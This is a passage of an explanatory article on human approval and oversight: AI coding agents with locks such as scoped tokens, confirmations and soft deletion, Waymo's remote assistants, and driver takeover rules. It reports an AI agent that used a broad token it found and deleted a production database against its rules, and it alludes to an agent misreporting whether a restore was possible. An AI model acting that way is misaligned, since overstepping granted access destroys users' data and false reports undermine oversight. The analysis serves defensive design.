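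The software that blocks an action needs its own way to recognise danger. AWS's guide for companies that build agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, advises against leaving the final decision to a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker's text could lead it to classify the request as low-risk. AWS recommends fixed rules, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. Under these rules, read-only operations run without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, relies on a model to decide.

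### How the locks work

The locks that would have stopped these deletions already existed. In a consensus report from a meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The first of their ten principles for agents is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

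Giving an agent its own token limits what it can do, because the server checks each request against what that token allows. Railway offers tokens that reach everything in an account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment such as staging. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token the agent found had the widest scope. With a staging token, the same request would have failed.

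A narrow token doesn't help if the agent can also reach a broad one. Crane's agent ran on a developer's machine, could read the developer's files, and used whatever it found there. Railway now steers agents towards a connection that leaves no token on the disk. The user logs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may access, and the agent receives short-lived access to a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and the agent in this incident bypassed the tools Railway had designed for it, so Abdelwahab's claim that the new connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

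If a request is within the agent's permissions but dangerous, the next lock is an *approval bound to the exact action*. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building agents, offers two versions. With user confirmation, Bedrock pauses before the agent runs a particular function, such as "delete volume". It sends the function's name and the values the agent filled in to the company's application, which shows them to the user to approve or reject. With return of control, Bedrock gives the whole call to the application, which can ask a person, run its own checks, correct a value or refuse. A developer turns on return of control for a whole group of actions, so it suits groups in which every function needs the same treatment.

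Both versions assume that the user is also the approver. When the reviewer is someone else, AWS suggests a workflow that pauses, issues a token for that one step, and can't continue until the token is returned. An approval application receives the token, shows the reviewer the request, and sends the token back with the answer, which releases or ends the step. The reviewer never handles the credentials.

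A confirmation prompt can fail if it doesn't make clear what will be deleted. Railway's API identified the volume by an ID, so Crane might have approved a prompt asking him to confirm the deletion of "3d2c42fb". He suggests a message naming the service that uses the volume, which would have exposed the agent's error. AWS recommends highlighting the main factors for the reviewer and storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences where the reviewer can open them.

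*Expiry* limits how long a permission lasts, and it applies first to the request for permission. If no reviewer answers in time, the workflow can pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the operation. In the two Bedrock versions, the company's own application has to do this, so requests don't time out unless a developer writes the timeout. On AWS's platform for long-running agents, a program that stops responding to status checks while it waits for a person loses its session after 15 minutes, unless the developer runs the wait in the background.

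Approvals also need an end date. AWS accepts that a reviewer may approve a routine operation once and let later ones run without review, but only for a specific command, pattern of values or resource. Someone must be able to revoke the approval, and risky operations should either be excluded or need periodic reconfirmation. Crane's token was in effect a standing approval with none of these limits. He issued it for web domains, but it could also be used to delete a database.

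### Making the action reversible

The remaining locks are designed for cases where a bad action gets through. With *delayed deletion*, also called soft deletion, the service marks the data as deleted and stops using it but doesn't erase it until a set time has passed. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did on the website.

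Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. A box that requires someone to type "DELETE" wouldn't be enough, because the agent can type it. But Abdelwahab points out that customers' automated scripts have always relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests. A script that deletes test databases every night can't answer a text message. Delayed deletion lets such scripts keep working and also protects against deletions by an agent.

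The delay moves the person's decision from before the action to after it, so the reviewer can see the damage instead of having to predict what a command will do. But if nobody notices a soft deletion, the service erases the data on schedule, whereas an unanswered approval request would have left it intact. Crane noticed within minutes. At a company that works only on weekdays, a deletion on a Friday afternoon would become final on Sunday afternoon, before anyone was back. Messaging the owner at the time of deletion would mostly fix this problem.

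Soft deletion also covers only the kind of deletion it was built for. Replit warns that recovering a removed database is different from restoring rows or tables deleted from a database that still exists. An agent that empties every table does not delete the volume, so the 48-hour recovery period never starts.

To recover from a deletion, a company needs backups the agent can't reach, kept under credentials that neither the agent nor the machine it works on holds. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since delayed the deletion of customer backups as well. Either way, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer on whether Railway could recover anything. A company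 can't be sure its backups work until it has tried restoring one, and Lemkin's experience suggests that it shouldn't rely on the agent to say whether a restore is possible.

Some harm can't be undone. Railway restored Crane's data, but his customers had already spent a Saturday morning at their counters without their bookings. A recycle bin can't reverse an email to every client, a payment to a fraudster or a leaked password list either, so those actions need approval beforehand.

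### Where the locks fail

Rules that tell an agent to ask before deleting cover only the actions that somebody thought of. The rule that Crane's agent quoted back to him forbids destructive commands in git, the program that manages versions of code, unless the user requests them. The agent deleted a storage volume through a web request, which isn't a git command, so software that enforced the rule word for word would have allowed it. The agent wrote afterwards that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule named.

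Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an arrangement that uses deny and allow rules, as Claude Code does, and sends everything else to a person, so an action nobody anticipated reaches a reviewer. This produces more requests and therefore more approval fatigue. Huang and Zhou sort actions by how easily someone can reverse them and how much damage they could do, but concede that too fine a classification becomes a burden to maintain.

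Sorting actions by reversibility is useful because a company can make an irreversible action reversible. On 24 April, deleting a Railway volume through the API was irreversible. A week later, customers could undo it, although the agents were no more careful. Reviewers may no longer need to see the actions that a company makes reversible, so they can focus on payments and messages that can't be recalled.

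A second weakness is that a person may approve a task without realising what else it does. Replit's separation of databases stops the agent from touching live data directly, but the agent can still delete a column in the development database, and publishing the app then applies that deletion to the live one. Replit also drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms the rename when asked. A user who is trying to publish a new version of the app may well treat such questions as a formality.

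Harm can also build up from steps that are each safe, and a reviewer who approves steps one at a time won't catch it. Huang and Zhou propose nested containment, in which each layer limits the total damage whatever the agent does. They list isolation from the rest of the machine, restricted network access, limits on how often the agent may call a service, and spending caps. Citigroup's European desk lacked a limit of this kind. Tighter limits also prevent some useful work.

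The most common failure is probably that people grant broad access to save time. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Amazon's engineer had a broader role than anyone intended, and many Claude Code users have written similarly broad allow rules. A narrow permission takes a few minutes to set up, and the agent hits an error when it needs something the permission doesn't cover. A broad permission avoids that trouble, and its risk is easy to overlook until something goes wrong. AWS tells companies not to issue blanket grants, but a developer setting up a token alone has nobody to refuse them one. Railway has promised to rework the page, and defaulting to a short-lived token for one project would help more than a warning beside the broadest option.

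New locks also leave some older setups unprotected. Replit's rule covers only the databases that Replit manages, but an app may instead use an outside database whose password the user has stored in the project's settings. Replit advises users to check which database their app uses, and suggests asking the agent.

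## Robotaxis that ask a remote assistant what to do

Unlike the agents in those three deletions, robotaxis run by Waymo, the self-driving arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, stop and ask a person when they are unsure what to do. They carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and when the software finds a scene ambiguous, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who works at a screen and may be thousands of miles away. This arrangement failed in two ways within about three weeks. In San Francisco, the answers came too late, and cars waited at dark traffic lights. In Austin, an assistant gave a wrong answer, and a car drove past a school bus that was loading children.

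### What a car asks, and what an answer can do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where unusually placed cones make it unclear which lane is closed, so the car asks the assistant to confirm. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to check what happened a moment earlier. The car can also ask simpler questions, such as whether anyone is still inside or whether the cabin is clean.

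According to Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, a car sometimes asks a remote assistant as an extra check, even when it could confidently continue. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits and usually solves it before a person replies. Replies take seconds on average.

Besides answering questions, an assistant can ask the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it, for example through a private driveway that the car would normally avoid. Waymo's assistants can't drive a car remotely. The car decides whether a proposal is safe and may delay or refuse it. A Waymo video shows a car holding back from a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo sums up this arrangement in the title *Advice, not control* (2026). It also has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had used the tool only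 in training. Tesla lets its operators drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph, when everything else has failed.

Advice is easier to distinguish from control when a remote assistant proposes a path than when the assistant answers a factual question. The car can check a proposed path against its own sensors, which can detect a cyclist the assistant missed. When the car asks what something is, its sensors have often failed to settle the question, so it has much less to check the answer against.

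### Who the assistants are

About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This ratio is possible because the assistants don't monitor the cars. Software sends each request to a free assistant certified for that kind of question, who is then available for another request. Like a reviewer answering a pop-up, the assistant starts without knowing what came before, although rewinding the video helps.

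Half of Waymo's remote assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. All must hold a driving licence, though those in the Philippines hold a Philippine one. Waymo also checks applicants' driving records and tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition. A more experienced team, based only in the United States, handles crashes and dealings with the police. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

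Waymo measures assistants on correctness and handling time. Timing them keeps queues short, but it also gives them a reason not to rewind the video. An assistant who makes a mistake loses the certificate at once and must retrain before returning. Retraining helps if the assistant misunderstood the road rules, but it won't prevent misclicks, and ISMP Canada ranks education near the bottom of its list of remedies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that it investigates its assistants' errors and may change its tools or procedures as a result.

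### What seven companies refused to disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote assistants. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven refused to reveal how often assistants step in. Waymo also declined to describe any crash or near miss in which an assistant's advice played a part, or to release its rules on escalation and on how many cars each assistant may serve. It called this material confidential business information that would help its competitors. It did claim that requests for assistance per mile had fallen materially.

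The frequency of requests is a poor measure of how autonomous the cars are, because a company could lower it by letting its cars guess more often. Markey's office uses it to measure autonomy, but it would be more useful for judging the assistants. Without it, outsiders can't work out how often an assistant gets a question wrong or how rare dangerous questions are. Rarity matters because people pay less attention when nearly every request is harmless. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company followed the industry's recommended practice, but Waymo's letter doesn't include error rates from the audit.

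### Austin, 12 January 2026

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Austin's buses carry cameras that photograph drivers who don't, so the city has better records of these violations than most. By December 2025, Austin officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

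A software fault explains many of these. Waymo described it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the auto safety regulator. Cars that had stopped for a bus wrongly calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and had replaced the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The report does not describe a remote assistant playing any part.

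The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the January incident from video. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by, this one on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

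The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its account does not explain the assistant's answer. The assistant may have clicked the wrong button. The three cars that passed in the lane beside the bus were between it and the Waymo car and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Or the question may have misled the assistant, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "no" to either one produces the same reply. Asking them separately would at least have recorded what the assistant got wrong.

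Markey's office also suggests that the assistant may have lacked an American driving licence or received an outdated picture over a slow connection, but neither seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres, compared with 250 from the Philippines. The bus was also stationary throughout, so a picture delayed by 250 milliseconds would have shown the same stop arms.

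### What a single wrong answer could do

The NTSB has not yet judged the design, so any conclusion about it is inferred from the sequence of events. The car was stopped, which was the safest thing it could do, and one word from one person was enough to set it moving. Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Waymo says in its letter that the car can reject any guidance it deems unsafe, but this helps only if the car can detect that the guidance is unsafe. The assistant in Austin suggested no path for the car to check, and if the lane ahead was clear, the collision checks had nothing to reject. The rule against passing the bus applied only if its signals were active, and the assistant had just said they were not.

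The two possible wrong answers also have very different costs. A wrong "yes" keeps a car waiting for a minute or so, while a wrong "no" can send it towards children crossing the road. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's own sensors make it 90% sure that the bus is loading, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the chance that the bus is loading is still

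(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

If passing a loading bus is a thousand times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should pass only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 0.1%. One "no" from a very good assistant isn't nearly enough to bring the chance that low.

Three changes to the design might have stopped the car, though no investigator has tested them. The first is to get a *second view*. A second "no" from an assistant who hadn't seen the first answer would bring the chance down to about 0.4%, but only if the two people's errors were independent. Two people looking at the same blocked camera view will tend to make the same mistake, so looking again a few seconds later or from another camera may help more than asking a second person.

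The second is an *asymmetric burden of proof*. A "yes" from anyone, or no answer at all, would keep the car stopped. A "no" would let it go only if the car's own evidence also changed, for example if the stop arms folded in. The assistant could therefore make the car more cautious, but the assistant's answer alone could not overrule the car's sensors.

The strictest option is to keep the car stopped while the stop arms are visible, whatever the assistant answers. This is a lockout in Norman's sense, like Citigroup's hard limit on a whole basket. It works only if the software recognises the stop arms. The car stopped and asked about active signals, so it had presumably detected something, but the NTSB doesn't report what. Waymo would also need a way to release the lock when a bus breaks down with its arms out, and it could give that power to its senior team alone.

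Other measures would not depend on a remote assistant's answer. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and Waymo refused. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from buses. Koopman also asks what record of violations should make a company suspend service.

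### Waymo's response and the later incidents

Waymo replied to the NTSB's account in March that it appreciated the agency's work. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had given a fuller defence in January, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. He said that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that he was confident the cars did better than human drivers. Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers before its enforcement reduced them. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo did perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Settling the question would require the number of violations per encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, which neither Peña nor Koopman gives.

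Waymo also met with the school district in December to review data on bus lights in various conditions, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). The incidents continued. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370, 2026) reports that a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It said most of the violations had occurred after Waymo finished installing the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This may well reflect real progress, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. It is unclear how many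 of the later incidents began with an assistant's answer. This matters because correcting the driving software does not stop a car from following a wrong answer.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three weeks before the Austin incident, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

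Waymo (2026) described the breakdown in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

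Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People retrieved the car in the remaining cases, of which there were fewer than 64. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand.

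Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 crossings doesn't give a failure rate, because Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. The regulator had also asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations beyond the two-minute minimum. Waymo argued that the episode raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in its current rulemaking.

### When every car asks at once

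Suppose 10 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they clear 20 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 10 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one in line will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo hasn't published the size of its surge.

On an ordinary day the same 10 assistants would seem more than enough. If requests arrived independently at an average of 10 a minute, more than 20 would arrive in only about one minute out of 600. Waymo plans its staffing from the rate of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. That works as long as the cars' problems are unrelated, such as confusing cones on one street and a badly parked van on another. In a power cut, hundreds of cars can run into the same problem at once, so the usual average is a poor guide to the peak. A flood or a faulty software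 update could have the same effect.

The table applies several changes to the example, ignoring random variation.

| Change | Requests arriving per minute | Cleared per minute | Waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for the last in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 50 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 25 assistants | 50 | 50 | 0 | None |
| Cars ask 60% less often | 20 | 20 | 0 | None |
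| Two assistants check every request | 100 | 20 | 800 | 40 minutes |

If a company hires enough people for the worst evening of the year, most of them will be idle on all the others. The last row shows how much a second view adds to the queue if the company requires it for every request. Requiring it only when an assistant answers "no" to a question about a school bus would add very little.

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of questions. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they request fewer confirmations. One person's decision that the power is out can then replace hundreds of identical decisions about single intersections. A wrong mark would affect every car in the region, though the risk seems modest because a car can still treat each dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about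 dead traffic signals. An alert on the length of the whole queue would also catch surges with unforeseen causes.

### What a car does while it waits

More capacity only delays the point at which the queue gets too long, so a car also needs a safe default. Waiting was the right default in the case of the bus in Austin, but at a dark intersection a waiting car blocks other traffic, possibly including fire engines. It can also block other robotaxis, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures from that night. He suspected that Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests was part of the problem. In its account, Waymo confirms the backlog but doesn't describe how it ordered the queue.

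Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, also questions Waymo's classification of its cars as Level 4, which means that within set limits they handle everything, including their own failures, without a person. Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3, whose cars may depend on a driver to take over in time.

Other companies describe ways to deal with late answers. If no assistant responds, Aurora's trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. Waymo's letter says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants. In San Francisco the assistants were slow but the cars were still in contact with them, so a default triggered by lost contact would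 not have started. A time limit on the answer would have covered both lost contact and slow assistants.

A company could also use a limit on the expected wait to decide when to stop offering rides. In the example above, the wait reaches one minute 40 seconds after the surge begins, whereas Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests rose sharply. Each car already on the road would still need something safe to do when its time runs out, such as pulling over before it enters the intersection. An overloaded team should first answer the cars that are blocking traffic and leave cabin checks until last. A car that has stopped for a school bus can safely wait.

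## Cars that ask the driver to take over

A robotaxi that needs help can stop and wait for a remote assistant. A private car on a motorway has a driver inside, but at 130 km/h it travels 36 metres every second and can't just stop in its lane while the driver decides what to do.

*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) divides such cars into two kinds. In assisted driving, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver stays responsible and must watch the road. In automated driving, the car takes full responsibility while the automation is on. The driver may look away but must resume driving when the car issues a takeover request.

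Assisted and automated driving leave different steps of the handoff to the driver. In assisted driving, the driver has to notice when the car is about to make a mistake. Until then they can only watch, which Bainbridge found people do badly. In automated driving, the car asks the driver to take over, but the driver may be halfway through an email. The car has to keep driving while they look up, work out what is around them and take the wheel. The request therefore needs a time limit, and the car needs a safe fallback in case the driver hasn't taken over by then.

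### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out this handoff in more detail than any rule for software agents. It covers cars that keep themselves in a lane for long periods on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version capped their speed at 60 km/h, and the current one allows 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties.

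To confirm that the driver is available to take over, the car must have detected at least two separate signs, such as a blink, a head movement or a touch on the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, followed by a takeover request within 15 seconds. It also issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The driver does not have to watch the road, since the system is meant to let them look elsewhere.

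If the car knows in advance that it will have to stop driving itself, for instance at a motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still come to a standstill before that point if the driver never responds. When it meets something it couldn't foresee, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, or when one of its own parts fails, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.

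The table gives the earliest timing for a driver who doesn't respond. The distances are for a car that holds 130 km/h until it starts to brake, and then brakes at the regulation's limit for an ordinary stop.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other entertainment on its screens | 0 m |
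| By 4 seconds | Makes the request stronger and adds vibration if there was none | 144 m |
| From 10 seconds | Turns on the hazard lights and begins the minimal risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Stands still | About 520 m |

If the driver does not take over, the car defaults to a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping in the least dangerous place it can reach. Manufacturers must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond, but after a severe failure the car may start the manoeuvre at once. A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could travel for about a minute before the car stops: up to 30 seconds before the car detects that the driver seems unavailable, 15 of warning, 10 of takeover request and 9 of braking.

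The car keeps driving during all this, and it must still brake or swerve if something appears in front of it. The request ends only when the driver switches the system off or the manoeuvre begins.

When a driver takes the wheel, the car must also confirm from the direction of their gaze or head that they are attentive before the system switches off. This is an interlock in Norman's sense, because it makes the driver look before driving. A driver who steers firmly, or who brakes or accelerates with a hand on the wheel, can take control without this check, which seems sensible for someone who has just seen a danger that the car has missed.

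If the car stops by itself, it won't move again without the driver, and the driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the engine. This is a mild penalty for ignoring the request to take over, and it keeps the car from setting off again while the driver is asleep.

The regulation has gaps that a carmaker can't easily close. The car can darken its own screens but not the phone in the driver's hand. Stopping is also dangerous, because other vehicles can hit a car standing in a motorway lane. That is presumably part of the reason the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach the hard shoulder.

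### Volvo's test track

Most cars with driving automation today only assist the driver, who gets no such sequence. Carmakers instead rely on reminding drivers to keep their eyes on the road and, in some cars, their hands on the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these reminders work.

The 106 participants were Volvo employees who didn't work on automated driving. Each sat behind the wheel of a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly as it followed another car around a test track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the lead car swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car.

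In the first experiment, 30 people were told that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. They got no reminders to do so. The car braked for the object by itself. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the object appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, so 76 drivers had to act. All of them got reminders when they looked away too long. Sixteen had read a two-page manual on their duty to supervise. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which explained that the car doesn't detect objects on the road. Half of them also got reminders to hold the wheel.

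| Preparation and reminders | Object | Drivers | Hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual; eyes on the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training; eyes on the road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training; eyes on the road | Dummy car | 15 | 3 |
| Training; eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training; eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Dummy car | 15 | 5 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for longer than eight seconds, and nearly every driver was watching the road just before reaching the object. But among the trained drivers, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

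Many of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object, and some realised too late that it wouldn't. One said they had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. In Reason's terms this was a mistake, whereas reminders to look or to hold the wheel are remedies for lapses. The training addressed the belief directly, but half an hour of flawless driving seems to have outweighed it. One bad experience didn't correct the belief either. The 16 drivers in the second experiment had seen the car drift out of its lane a quarter of an hour earlier, when six of them did nothing. Five of the 16 still hit the bag.

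Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos of the 76 drivers. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that the car would handle the object; 26 reported low trust. High-trust drivers began to steer about 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel. However, the drivers rated their trust only afterwards, so the crash may have influenced some answers.

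Despite this result, monitoring drivers' eyes may be useful. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, about 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so looking at it in the last few seconds may not make up for what they missed earlier. Holding the wheel might also help when a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a failure this experiment didn't include.

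The 28% figure is not an estimate for real roads, since the drivers knew they were in a study, the object was soft, and test staff sat in the back. The study also had no comparison group that drove manually toward the same object, so some of the crashes might have happened without automation.

Pipkorn reports that no driver crashed when an automated car issued a takeover request before the same event. The request made it clear to drivers that driving was now their job, which the reminders and the training had failed to do. But a car can only issue a request about something it has detected, and the car in Victor and colleagues' experiment had not detected the object.

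### How long drivers take

Whether ten seconds is enough time to take over depends on what the driver was doing. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take. On average, they took longer when they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes, when the request was only visual, and when they had not already taken over in the same experiment. They took less time when the situation was urgent. Age had no consistent effect. A later *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, attributes a 64.7% reduction in takeover time to takeover alerts and a 14.8% reduction to head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road.

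A carmaker can't set its time limit by the average takeover time, because the slow drivers are the ones who crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could take much longer than the averages in their data. The spread of takeover times also rises with the average, so distraction is more dangerous than the average suggests. In an invented example where takeover times follow a bell curve with an average of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, about one driver in 740 would need more than ten seconds. If holding a phone raised both figures by half, to 6 and 3, about one in 11 would.

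Drivers take over faster when the situation is urgent, so some of the delay in calmer situations is probably choice, as when a driver finishes reading a paragraph first. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on the difference between drivers' ability to take over and their motivation to do so. A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one, and their analysis measured only how long drivers took, not how well they drove afterwards.

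Pipkorn's experiments on a test track and on public roads are fairly reassuring about how drivers handle takeover requests. Every driver responded to the request, and those who received it before a hazard appeared generally coped about as well as in manual driving. Earlier simulator studies had found longer delays and more crashes. Pipkorn suspects that the simulators were partly responsible, because they lack real motion and people take more risks in them. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that supervising drivers reacted to hazards later than manual drivers did, and with less time left before a collision, but the same caution applies because it was also a simulator study.

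She also found that, for up to 15 seconds after the request, drivers looked at the road less than manual drivers do. They glanced at the dashboard, the wheel and the controls. Under UN Regulation 157, the car checks the driver's attention only around the moment it releases control, and any one of three signs is enough, including a head turned mainly towards the driving task. A driver could pass this check and then look down again. By then the car has stopped steering, except for some optional help that fades out, though automatic emergency braking stays on.

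### Hands-free cars on American roads

Ford's BlueCruise is a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera checks their eyes. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) summarises the NTSB's March 2026 findings on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, both in early 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had probably been looking at a navigation display. In Philadelphia, a speeding Ford hit two stationary vehicles and killed both their drivers. The Ford's driver was drunk and using a phone. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away in either crash.

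The NTSB found that the drivers relied too much on the automation and that the driver monitoring was ineffective because it could miss glances away from the road. It urged Ford and federal regulators to improve the detection of distraction. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defect in BlueCruise.

Part of the problem is how BlueCruise is designed. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that when the car is traveling above 62 mph (100 km/h), its cruise control stops responding to stationary objects, so that it won't brake needlessly for bridges and road signs. Other systems, such as automatic emergency braking, may not react in time. A driver who has watched the car slow for traffic all morning has little reason to expect it to ignore a stationary object. Victor and colleagues' volunteers were at least told in advance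 that their car would miss some objects.

Ford had early warning that people misunderstand such systems. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential documents from 2018 and 2019 in which some test drivers failed to respond to warnings to retake control. In one trial, which used a General Motors system for comparison, 80% of drivers missed important cues when the system switched off, according to the article, and a quarter assumed that the car would keep steering if the lane markings disappeared. Ford says it then improved the displays and the wording of alerts, and has found no sign of confusion since the launch.

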